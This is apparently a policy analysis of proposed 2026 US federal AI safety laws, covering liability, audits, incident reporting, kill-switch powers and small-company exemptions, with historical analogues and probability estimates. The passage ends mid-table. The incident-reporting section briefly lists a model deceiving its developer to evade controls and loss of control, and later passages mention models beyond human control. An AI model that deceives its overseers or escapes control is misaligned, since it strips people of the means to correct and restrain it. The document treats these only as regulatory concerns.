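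Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 focus on AI agents. The Hawley–Murphy bill would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Under its reasonable-limits standard, liability would still depend on whether the company was careless. Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act goes further by making developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. It aims to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Trahan released the draft on the same day that Maria Cantwell published her framework on catastrophic risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

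A "duty of care" means something different in each proposal, depending on who enforces it. In the Senate talks, the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would give an injured person no direct remedy, though a court might treat a breach of the federal duty as evidence of carelessness in an ordinary negligence case. Blackburn's draft would put a duty on both developers and businesses that deploy AI. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the draft as a move toward product liability and says its savings clause may leave a lot of room for general state law, despite Blackburn's promise of one federal rulebook.

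Some advocates of overriding state AI rules would still allow ordinary injury claims. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, criticizes the patchwork of state rules for developers, but his draft statute preserves state authority over common law, consumer protection and contracts. This suggests that a deal on preemption need not include a broad liability shield.

### Would lawsuits make AI safer?

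The economic case for liability is that it gives developers a financial reason to prevent accidents. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on testing and thereby cut the chance of an accident that would cost other people $2 billion from 2% to 1%. The testing is worth doing because it prevents $20 million of expected harm, but the developer saves that $20 million only if it has to pay in full for accidents. If it never pays, testing saves it nothing. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) presents liability as an incentive to find risks before release. Unlike detailed regulation, liability doesn't require Congress to know which precautions work, because it gives the company, which knows its model best, a reason to find out.

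Liability gives a company too little incentive to take precautions when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose $50 million of precautions would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point, which prevents $1 billion of expected harm. A company worth $3 billion can lose only $3 billion, so the precautions reduce its expected losses by $30 million, and it has no financial reason to spend $50 million on them. The largest AI developers are worth far more than that, but a sufficiently large catastrophe could bankrupt any of them, and courts cannot compensate people who have died.

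A developer may not have enough money to compensate the victims of a catastrophe, which is a particular problem for proposals aimed at the worst outcomes. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm and would rule out the defense that a model "acted on its own". Victims would not need to prove a defect, but strict liability doesn't ensure that the developer can pay them. The institute's proposal for states covers more cases, since it would designate frontier models as products and let courts hold several companies responsible for the same harm. Weil has suggested making developers pay extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, while they still have money to pay. Compulsory insurance, as for nuclear reactors, would also help if insurers could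 estimate the risks well enough to set a price.

Lawsuits are slow as well. A developer may release several generations of models between an accident and a verdict, and many cases end in confidential settlements from which other companies learn little. Victims may be unable to show which model caused a cyberattack or whether a safer design would have stopped it. Liability can even discourage testing, because a test that reveals a danger becomes evidence that the company knew about it. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by making developers liable for risks they reasonably should have foreseen. Excessive liability can also discourage useful services. A developer that charges a small fee for medical advice but faces an enormous claim if the advice is wrong may refuse to offer it, even if it would save lives on balance.

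Most of these objections support using liability alongside safety rules, rather than relying on existing law as the administration prefers, because lawsuits work worst for the catastrophes that the rules are mainly meant to prevent. In a statement to senators, the Institute for Law & AI recommended combining liability with safety rules. Its proposal would require developers to test for unexpected abilities and to monitor and report harm after release, hold a person or company responsible when a model acts without oversight, and limit powerful developers' use of contracts to pass the cost to others. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares deterrence, market-driven governance and quick relief for victims, and concludes that combining them is the difficult part.

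### Which outcome is likely

| Year | What companies sought | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | A cap on liability for reactor accidents | A cap, with compulsory insurance |
| 1995 | Limits on shareholder suits | Conditional protection |
| 1996 | Protection from suits over users' posts | A broad shield |
| 1996 | Limits on product liability suits | Nothing, after a veto |
| 1998 | An end to state class actions over securities fraud | A bar with exceptions |
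| 1998 | Protection from suits over users' copyright infringement | A conditional safe harbor |
| 1999 | Limits on Y2K suits | Temporary limits that excluded injuries |
| 2008 | Immunity for phone companies that helped with warrantless surveillance | A shield for past conduct |
| 2015 | Protection for sharing data on cyber threats | A conditional safe harbor |
| 2020 | A shield for businesses against pandemic suits | Nothing |

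In ten attempts to get protection from lawsuits, companies got a broad shield twice, partial or conditional protection six times and nothing twice. With three possible outcomes, the rule of succession estimates the chance of each as (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 3), where *k* is the number of times it occurred in *n* attempts. That gives 23% for a broad shield, 54% for partial or conditional protection and 23% for nothing. The table excludes FOSTA because companies were defending a protection they already had.

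These figures greatly overstate AI developers' chances. Companies chose when to ask for protection, and successful requests are again easier to find than failed ones. All ten attempts also aimed mainly to limit lawsuits, whereas an AI safety law would mainly regulate companies. Congress often leaves injury claims alone in regulatory laws. The 2016 chemicals law restricted state regulators but explicitly preserved people's right to sue for damages.

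The coalition would also be narrower than in 1999, because developers and the businesses that use their models each want the other to be liable. Under the RISE Act, doctors and lawyers could still be sued in cases where the developer was protected. The AI LEAD Act would shield many business users and leave developers liable. Hospitals and banks therefore have less reason to support a shield for developers than Intel's customers had to support the Y2K Act, which protected almost every business.

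A federal right to sue also faces obstacles. Privacy bills that included one failed in 2022 and 2024, and the 2003 spam law let internet providers and governments sue but not recipients. The main success, FOSTA, dealt with a narrow crime. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the new majority plans to include company liability in its proposals. Democrats would still need the votes of four Republican senators, and Hawley is the only one who has repeatedly sponsored such bills. The administration's support for liability makes a veto somewhat less likely, but the administration has so far praised existing law and has not asked for a new right to sue.

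| Outcome, if Congress passes an AI safety law by the end of 2028 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Full shield from injury claims | 3% |
| Conditional safe harbor or cap | 20% |
| New federal right for injured people to sue, without a safe harbor | 15% |
| Silence or a savings clause that leaves state injury law in place | 62% |

These estimates are again judgment calls, and the gap between the middle two is too small to mean much. The last outcome could include a duty of care that only the government enforces, which has perhaps a 35% chance of appearing in a law. A law that is silent on liability would be riskier for victims than one with an explicit savings clause, because a developer could argue that a state verdict conflicts with its federally approved safety plan.

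If companies win a safe harbor, the most plausible version would protect a developer from punitive damages when it had followed an audited safety plan. That would give industry a reason to accept audits and would still let victims recover their losses. A huge verdict for a business that lost profits would strengthen developers' case for a safe harbor, just as fear of Y2K suits helped companies win limits on liability in 1999. If the first large cases concern deaths, Congress is more likely to make suits easier, as it did after courts dismissed trafficking victims' suits against Backpage.

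## Safety testing, audits and incident reporting

People can sue only after an accident has hurt them, while testing, audit and reporting duties apply earlier. Congress has seldom imposed these duties on an industry that objected unless a disaster or scandal came first. Companies fight hardest over who decides whether a product is safe, and are much more willing to accept a duty to publish their plans or report what went wrong.

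### Cybersecurity in three attempts

In February 2012 Senators Joseph Lieberman, an independent, and Susan Collins, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect power grids, pipelines and water systems from hackers. The Department of Homeland Security would have identified the systems whose failure could cause mass casualties or economic catastrophe and set security requirements for them. Each year, owners would have certified that they met the requirements or submitted an outside assessment. The bill would have shielded compliant companies from punitive damages after an attack.

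The US Chamber of Commerce argued that federal rules would be expensive and soon out of date. In July the sponsors made the standards voluntary. Industry would propose security practices, a council of agencies would approve them, and companies that adopted them would get legal protection. The Chamber still opposed the bill, partly because it let existing regulators turn the voluntary practices into binding rules. On August 2 the Senate voted 52–46 to end debate, eight short of the 60 votes needed, and a second attempt in November got 51.

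The sponsors had dropped the main requirement in their bill and won over almost none of the organized opposition. Opponents had little reason to bargain, because existing policy would continue if no bill passed. President Obama then ordered a federal standards agency to write a voluntary security framework with industry, which it published in 2014.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets private companies tell the government and one another about threats, such as the address of a malicious server, but requires nothing of them. It protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its procedures, which include removing unrelated personal information. It also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law. This time the Chamber lobbied for the bill. Civil liberties groups and some technology companies, including Apple and Twitter, opposed it on privacy grounds. The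 Senate passed it 74–21, and Congress attached the final version to the year-end spending package.

Voluntary sharing had uneven results. The department's inspector general found that the amount of threat data shared through its automated system fell 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large contributor stopped. The act expired in September 2025, and Congress temporarily revived it six weeks later. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act has no such clause.

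In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States for several days. A Senate bill that July would have given companies 24 hours to report serious attacks and allowed fines of up to 0.5% of annual revenue per day, or $50 million a day for a company with $10 billion in sales. Trade associations asked for at least 72 hours and objected to the fines. Negotiators left the proposal out of that year's defense bill, but Congress put a revised version in a spending package in March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

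The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) gives companies 72 hours to report a major incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. Congress replaced proposed fines with subpoenas and, if a company ignores one, a civil suit. The law also protects companies by barring plaintiffs from using the reports as evidence. The reporting requirement takes effect only when the responsible agency issues a final rule, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline. A measure of whether provisions survive into the final law would count this requirement as weakened.

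Since 2012, a famous attack had made a purely voluntary system harder to defend, and the sponsors were now asking for much less. CIRCIA requires companies to report security failures but does not set security standards for them.

### Letting manufacturers certify themselves

The Federal Aviation Administration has to approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, but it has long let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Manufacturers argue that the agency could never hire enough engineers to do all of it, but the arrangement means that employees are judging their own company's product.

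Boeing and other manufacturers wanted the FAA to delegate more tasks to them. The agency's 2018 funding law, which President Trump signed on October 5, required it to fully delegate the tasks in each manufacturer's approved manual unless it later found that a limit was needed for safety or the public interest. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, faulty sensor data triggered software that pushed the plane's nose down.

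The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, so the 2018 law did not cause the crashes. The government's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Congress tightened the system in December 2020, again inside a spending package. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and it cannot delegate work on novel safety-critical features until it has reviewed them. Manufacturers must disclose more about these features, and supervisors who pressure the designated employees face penalties. Congress kept delegation, however, and two years later it softened one of the new safeguards by lifting a deadline that could have blocked two more versions of the 737 MAX because they lacked a modern crew-alerting system. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, where the planes are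 built, co-wrote the Senate's 2020 bill and is in line to chair the committee that would handle AI safety.

Carmakers asked to set their own safety standards, but the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 gave that power to the federal government. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and General Motors then hired investigators to look into his private life. The company's president apologized before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. No member of either chamber voted against the act, though the Senate rejected criminal penalties for deliberate violations.

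Carmakers avoided having to get government approval before selling cars. Each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles meet the standards, while regulators buy some to test and can act against defects afterward. This compromise has lasted sixty years, and it works fairly well when dangers emerge through individual crashes and the manufacturer can recall the cars. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights someone has stolen or copied.

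### Safety plans and the people who check them

The FRONTIER Act combines parts of the car and aircraft models. A large developer would have to publish a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does about the risk. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, although Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls the department's power to write rules "narrow". Developers would choose their own risk thresholds, but they would have to follow their frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

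The bill provides for two kinds of outside check, because a developer could easily comply with a framework that required little. Every large developer would hire an auditor once a year to examine whether it had followed its framework. The largest would also hire a "verification organization", licensed by Commerce, to judge whether the framework was adequate. These organizations would report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time.

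The developer would choose and pay both. For the yearly audit, the developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. Evaluators would get access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to the developer's security rules, and would have to disclose any important limits on what they saw. A developer that blocked access could be fined.

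Enforcement becomes weaker once an evaluator finds a problem. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the evaluator then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. But the House's published text does not list refusing to make the recommended fix as a punishable violation. The Commerce Department could order another assessment, but it could force a change only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

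The adequacy test is also lenient, because it accepts precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected harm of $1 billion, so an evaluator could reasonably approve it if it would bring $5 billion in benefits.

Whether an evaluator paid by the developer can be strict depends on who can punish it for being lax. Companies chose and paid their own financial auditors before the Enron and WorldCom frauds, and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 kept that arrangement. It also created a board to register and inspect auditors, and barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. The Senate passed its version of the bill 97–0, less than three weeks after WorldCom admitted its fraud.

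Congress has been less willing to stop companies from choosing who evaluates them. During the debate on the 2010 Dodd–Frank banking law, the Senate voted 64–35 for Al Franken's amendment to have a board assign credit-rating agencies to banks that wanted ratings. House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a study, and regulators never set up the assignment system.

The FRONTIER Act follows the Sarbanes–Oxley approach. An evaluator would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But the bill would protect licensed evaluators from suits over a catastrophe unless the victim proves willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. It would also let a developer replace a demanding evaluator with a more accommodating one, unless Commerce's rules prevent this.

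King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that licensing evaluators is better than writing technical standards into law, because methods and models change quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a coalition letter that September asking Senate leaders to go further, with binding standards set by the government, not by AI companies, and compulsory independent audits. The signers ranged from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, and that variety should help a bill in committee.

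| Proposal | Who would examine models | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Licensed evaluators whom the developer picks | The commerce secretary, by emergency order |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | The Energy Department | Nobody, if the developer takes part in testing |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Unsettled | The government, though the company could sue |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
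| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Outside evaluators | The government, in an emergency |

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the last of these on November 19, the same day as Trahan's revised outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and minimum standards that states could exceed. Maloy's support shows that a Republican can back both safety duties and state authority. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the wording. In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan likewise promised to release the full bill text later, so nobody can yet compare the two bills' audit clauses line by line.

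### Reporting incidents

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to Commerce within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. The June draft had allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so this is one of the few duties that became stricter between drafts.

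Four kinds of event would count:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or changes to or theft of them
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Three of the four do not require anyone to be hurt, so regulators would hear about near misses, which are much more common than disasters and often have the same causes. Developers would also send Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. The summaries are useful because a company may run its most capable model privately for months before releasing it.

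If CIRCIA is a guide, companies will ask for a rule that keeps incident reports out of court. The FRONTIER Act limits access to the reports but contains no such rule, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them. Sponsors could grant the request without giving up much, since a victim could still find the same facts in the company's own records.

Section 113 of the June draft would have barred developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but the July bill has no equivalent. The July bill's reporting channel lets members of the public submit incidents confidentially, which might help an employee who wanted to stay anonymous but would not protect one whose employer found out. The June draft was much longer, so the sponsors may have meant to leave the subject for another bill.

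### Government testing

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, weights or training data on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Models would not have to pass the tests, so a developer could release one that did badly. The program would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the department would have to propose a permanent system of oversight, which could include licensing.

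The Senate negotiators had not settled who would run the tests. Stan writes that Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts. The industry prefers to let companies lead. Thom Tillis, a Republican who disagreed with Trump that AI danger is a hoax, still told Roll Call that regulation should start with industry, and that Congress could then put some of the industry's rules into law.

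Some testing already happens without a statute. On June 1, 2026, Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but eleven days later Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. The *Lawfare* analysis treats the result as licensing in practice. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the day after the order (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

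The voluntary system makes a compulsory one both easier and harder to pass. Developers have already built the procedures for giving the government early access, so a legal duty would burden them less than it would have in 2025. Hawley treats the existing testing as a reason to legislate, but a senator who opposes new rules can say that the testing is already happening. Trahan wants the testing done at the Commerce Department, where the public can see it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

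Companies' strongest reason to want a statute may be protection from the government. A company now can't predict which results will lead officials to object, or what they will do about it. A law could set deadlines for officials and require them to give reasons.

### The power to block a model

Most of the proposals would let someone stop a dangerous model, but they differ on who would have to go to court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use before finishing a full assessment. The secretary would normally first warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger was too urgent.

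This provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to decide. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. A court could normally review the order only after it became final, although the developer could bring constitutional objections at any time.

Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day. A 45-day suspension would cost the developer $2.25 billion in revenue before a judge considered whether the danger was real, which is why companies want a court involved early. The maximum fine for violating an order, $10 million per violation per day, would be less than the model's daily revenue, so the main deterrent would be the threat of up to 10 years in prison for deliberate violations.

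Anthropic's draft would reverse the order by making Commerce go to court first. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public. The draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The Senate talks took a middle course, in which the government would act first and the company could challenge it in court.

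Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act set almost the same threshold for action: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft covers only threats from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). The FRONTIER Act also covers help with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

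The thresholds apply to expected harm, so officials would not have to wait for 50 deaths, but they are still high. The Colonial Pipeline attack, which moved Congress to require incident reports, killed nobody and probably caused far less than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI model had been about to carry it out, Commerce might have had no power to intervene under either text. Each of the two 737 MAX crashes would have easily passed the threshold for deaths.

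Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The FRONTIER Act deals with most of this: it puts the commerce secretary in charge, covers modified copies of a blocked model and defines the trigger. It can do little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers, because an order under the act binds only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them.

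Ted Lieu's bill would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on December 4, goes furthest. It would require independent testing before any use or release and ban the most dangerous systems. Congress has given regulators that kind of control over drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, but it regulated those industries in stages over decades, and none of them began with hundreds of millions of users.

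### An antitrust exemption for safety

Two AI developers that agree to delay their next models for safety reasons may be breaking antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed an exemption in July 2026 as an amendment to the defense bill. The amendment borrows definitions from the 2015 cybersecurity law (Congressional Record, 2026).

The amendment would let companies share information and help one another with serious AI security risks. They could also jointly delay or limit a model if they first told the attorney general what the risk was and how far the restriction would go. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only for safety. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an arrangement that unreasonably harmed competition.

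The notices would stay secret, which protects details about dangerous capabilities but prevents customers and rivals from objecting. The information-sharing part forbids price-fixing in nearly the same words as the 2015 law, but leaves out that law's ban on exchanging customer lists and information about future competitive plans. Some narrowing of that ban was probably necessary, because it's hard to discuss the safety of an unreleased model without discussing plans to release it.

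The Senate did not vote on the amendment when the two senators filed it. Gold reported that senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. The proposed exemption has a good chance of eventually becoming law because it imposes no requirements on companies and resembles something Congress has already passed. If Congress enacts an AI safety law by the end of 2028, there is perhaps a 35% chance that the law will include such an exemption. The exemption could also pass separately.

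### Which duties are likely to survive

| Year | Measure | Duty that backers wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Vehicle safety act | Federal standards for cars | Kept, with self-certification |
| 2002 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act | Oversight of auditors | Kept |
| 2010 | Dodd–Frank Act | A board to assign credit raters | Dropped in favor of a study |
| 2012 | Cybersecurity bill | Standards for critical infrastructure | Made voluntary, then the bill failed |
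| 2020 | Aircraft certification act | More FAA control over delegated checks | Kept |
| 2022 | CIRCIA | Prompt reports of cyberattacks | Weakened |

The duty survived in four of the five laws that passed, so the rule of succession gives an estimate of 5/7, or 71%. The table leaves out the 2015 law, which imposed no duty on companies, and the 2018 law, which loosened an existing one. Dodd–Frank contained many other duties that survived, so counting all its clauses would raise the figure.

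The estimate is too high for an AI law passed in ordinary times. All five successful laws followed a disaster or scandal, and the one bill that did not follow such an event failed. The president also opposes new restrictions on AI companies, and in the 98-issue study, proposed changes were less likely to succeed when the president opposed them. The figures in the next table therefore start from 71%, then are lowered for duties that would let outsiders overrule a developer and raised for duties that developers already meet voluntarily.

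| Provision | Survives in some form | Survives intact | In some form, after a serious accident | Intact, after a serious accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks | 80% | 55% | 90% | 70% |
| Incident reporting | 80% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| Outside audits | 55% | 30% | 75% | 50% |
| Government testing | 55% | 15% | 75% | 35% |
| Power to block a model | 35% | 20% | 65% | 45% |

All the figures are judgment calls that assume Congress passes an AI safety law by the end of 2028. The starting texts are the FRONTIER Act as introduced and, for testing, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. An audit clause counts as weakened if evaluators need no license, a testing clause if participation is voluntary, and a blocking clause if the government must first persuade a court. A serious accident is one in which an AI model clearly played a large part and which killed dozens of people or cost more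 than $1 billion.

Requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports are the most likely to become federal law, because the largest developers already publish safety plans and because reporting leaves companies in control of their products. Audit requirements are less certain. A federal floor would let states set stricter rules, so it would give companies less in return for accepting audits than the June draft's override of state laws.

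Government testing is the provision most likely to survive in a weakened form. The easiest compromise is to write the existing voluntary program into law. That would give it money and a legal basis, but any company could still stop cooperating, as the contributor to the threat-sharing system did.

An accident would probably increase support most for a power to block models, since voters would ask why nobody had stopped the one that caused it. Congress answered the pipeline attack with a reporting law and the plane crashes with a certification law, so it would probably pass a different law after a cyberattack by a runaway model than after an accident involving a biological weapon. If the model had passed an outside audit, Congress might tighten the licensing of evaluators, as it did for accountants, or rely on government testers instead.

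Smaller incidents seem to change proposals more easily than laws. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Lieu's bill followed an "unprecedented" cyber incident. The September letter to Senate leaders cited similar incidents over the summer, but the Senate talks still stalled before the election.

Congress can also take a long time to legislate after a disaster. The aircraft law came 21 months after the second crash, and the reporting law came 10 months after the pipeline attack. Congress was fastest in 2002, when a Senate committee had an auditing bill ready for the floor as WorldCom collapsed. If an AI disaster happens, the text committees have already prepared will probably matter more than anything lobbyists propose afterward. The wording of a bill is therefore worth contesting even if the bill has no chance of passing this year.

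## Exemptions for smaller companies

Safety plans, audits and incident reports would take a much larger share of a startup's budget than of Google's, so most bills that require them exempt small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives several examples of similar size limits in other American laws. Businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue are generally exempt from the record-keeping rules of federal wage law, employers with at most ten workers need not keep certain injury logs, and banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra supervision.

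Exempting companies below a size threshold wins over the opponents legislators least want to disappoint, since every member of Congress represents small businesses and few represent a frontier developer. Sponsors also give up little, because a few large companies usually account for most of the activity they want to regulate. For example, in May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed exempting most public companies from one audit requirement. According to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*, about 81% of companies would be exempt, but the rest account for about 93.5% of the value of publicly traded shares.

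The opponents who remain are few and rich, the kind of group that Olson expected to organize best.

### The JOBS Act

The number of companies going public fell steeply after 2000, and investors in startups blamed regulation. In 2011 a private group, the IPO Task Force, formed to propose changes to the rules for initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. Its chair, the venture capitalist Kate Mitchell (2011), told senators that it included chief executives, investors, securities lawyers, academics and investment bankers. The group's report used the term "emerging growth" for the companies it wanted to help. Joel Trotter, a lawyer on the task force, drafted the provisions that became Title I of the Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*.

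A company qualified if it had less than $1 billion in annual revenue, and it could keep the status for up to five years after going public. It could publish two years of audited accounts instead of three, sound out investors before filing public documents, and skip an audit of its accounting controls. Most companies that go public fall under the revenue limit. SEC chair Mary Schapiro warned that the definition would remove protections for investors in very large companies. A rival Senate proposal would have set the limit at $350 million, but it failed to get 60 votes.

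The House passed the bill 390–23 on March 8, 2012, with the White House's support. The Senate tightened the rules on crowdfunding and passed it 73–26 two weeks later, and President Obama signed it on April 5. LegiScan lists 34 Republican and 20 Democratic sponsors. According to Cooley's *The JOBS Act Relaxes Requirements for Going Public and Being Public*, some critics called it the "boiler room legalization act", after the offices that sell worthless shares by telephone.

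Later studies found mixed effects. Dambra, Field and Gustafson estimated in 2015 that the act led to 21 more IPOs a year, an increase of about 25%, with the largest gains among biotechnology and drug companies. They controlled for market conditions, but biotechnology shares were booming at the time, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon studied 312 emerging growth companies and found in 2017 that they paid no less in legal, accounting and underwriting fees. The larger companies that the act made newly eligible sold their shares at a bigger discount to the first day's trading price, perhaps because investors knew less about them. Trotter (2023) told a House committee that people had called Title I the act's most successful part, though he is not a neutral judge.

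### The audit that small companies avoided

The exemption from the audit of accounting controls was part of a much longer fight. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act requires managers of public companies to assess their companies' safeguards against accounting errors, and an outside auditor to check that assessment. The limits below mostly depend on a company's public float, the value of its shares held by outside investors.

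| Year | Who acted | What happened to the auditor requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | SEC | Applied it to companies with a float of at least $75 million and postponed it for the rest |
| 2010 | Congress, in Dodd–Frank | Permanently exempted companies below $75 million |
| 2011 | SEC staff | Recommended no new exemptions |
| 2012 | Congress, in the JOBS Act | Exempted emerging growth companies |
| 2020 | SEC | Exempted companies with under $100 million in revenue and a float below $700 million |
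| 2026 | SEC | Proposed exempting companies with a float below $2 billion |

The auditors' trade group, the Center for Audit Quality, opposed the exemption. In 2010 it hoped the requirement would take effect for the smallest companies before senators could debate a permanent exemption, according to The Accountant. Congress granted the exemption that July in a law meant to make finance safer after the 2008 crisis. It covered nearly 6,000 companies, which together made up about 6% of the stock market's value. The Journal of Accountancy reported that SEC staff advised against widening the exemption further, but Congress did so within about a year.

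Losing the exemption raises a company's costs modestly. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's auditing agency, found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost it, and then generally leveled off.

The evidence that the exemption harms investors is weaker. GAO studied 100 companies that had corrected their published accounts. Of the exempt companies, 73% reported weak accounting controls, compared with 59% of the others, but the sample is so small that chance could easily explain the gap. An earlier GAO report, from 2013, found that exempt companies corrected their accounts more often than others. Neither comparison isolates the exemption's effect, because small companies might have more accounting problems even with an auditor's check.

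Every change to the exemption since 2010 has widened it, because companies just above a limit have a strong reason to ask for a higher one, while investors rarely notice the loss of one audit. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports that the 2026 proposal would exempt another 26.7% of the companies that report to the SEC.

### Three ways to define a large AI developer

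AI bills usually start with the computation used to train a model. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that computation is closely related to a model's abilities, is fairly easy to measure, and automatically excludes smaller developers because the largest training runs are expensive. A developer can also estimate it before training begins, but learns how the model performs on safety tests only afterward.

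Many bills add a financial test. California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, but it reserves its fuller duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as JD Supra explains. The June 2026 draft from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan used the same revenue figure for large developers, according to Roll Call. The FRONTIER Act replaced it with a combined test of revenue and spending:

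- Every developer above 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report safety incidents.
- Developers that also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would publish safety frameworks and hire yearly auditors.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over that period would also hire licensed evaluators.

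A third option is to ignore computation and base coverage only on the company. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research. They estimate that only five to ten American companies develop frontier systems.

The choice matters most for unusual companies, such as these three hypothetical ones. Calder Labs is a new research company that trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It has earned $20 million in three years and spent $2.4 billion, half of it last year. Midland Mutual is an insurer with $30 billion in annual revenue that trained a small model to sort claims. Petrel is a startup with 12 employees and $8 million in revenue. It downloaded an open-weight model, which the developer lets anyone copy, and trained it further for legal work. The developer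 used 4 × 10^26 operations to train the model, and Petrel added 10^24.

| Rule | Calder | Midland | Petrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 training operations | Covered | Exempt | Unclear |
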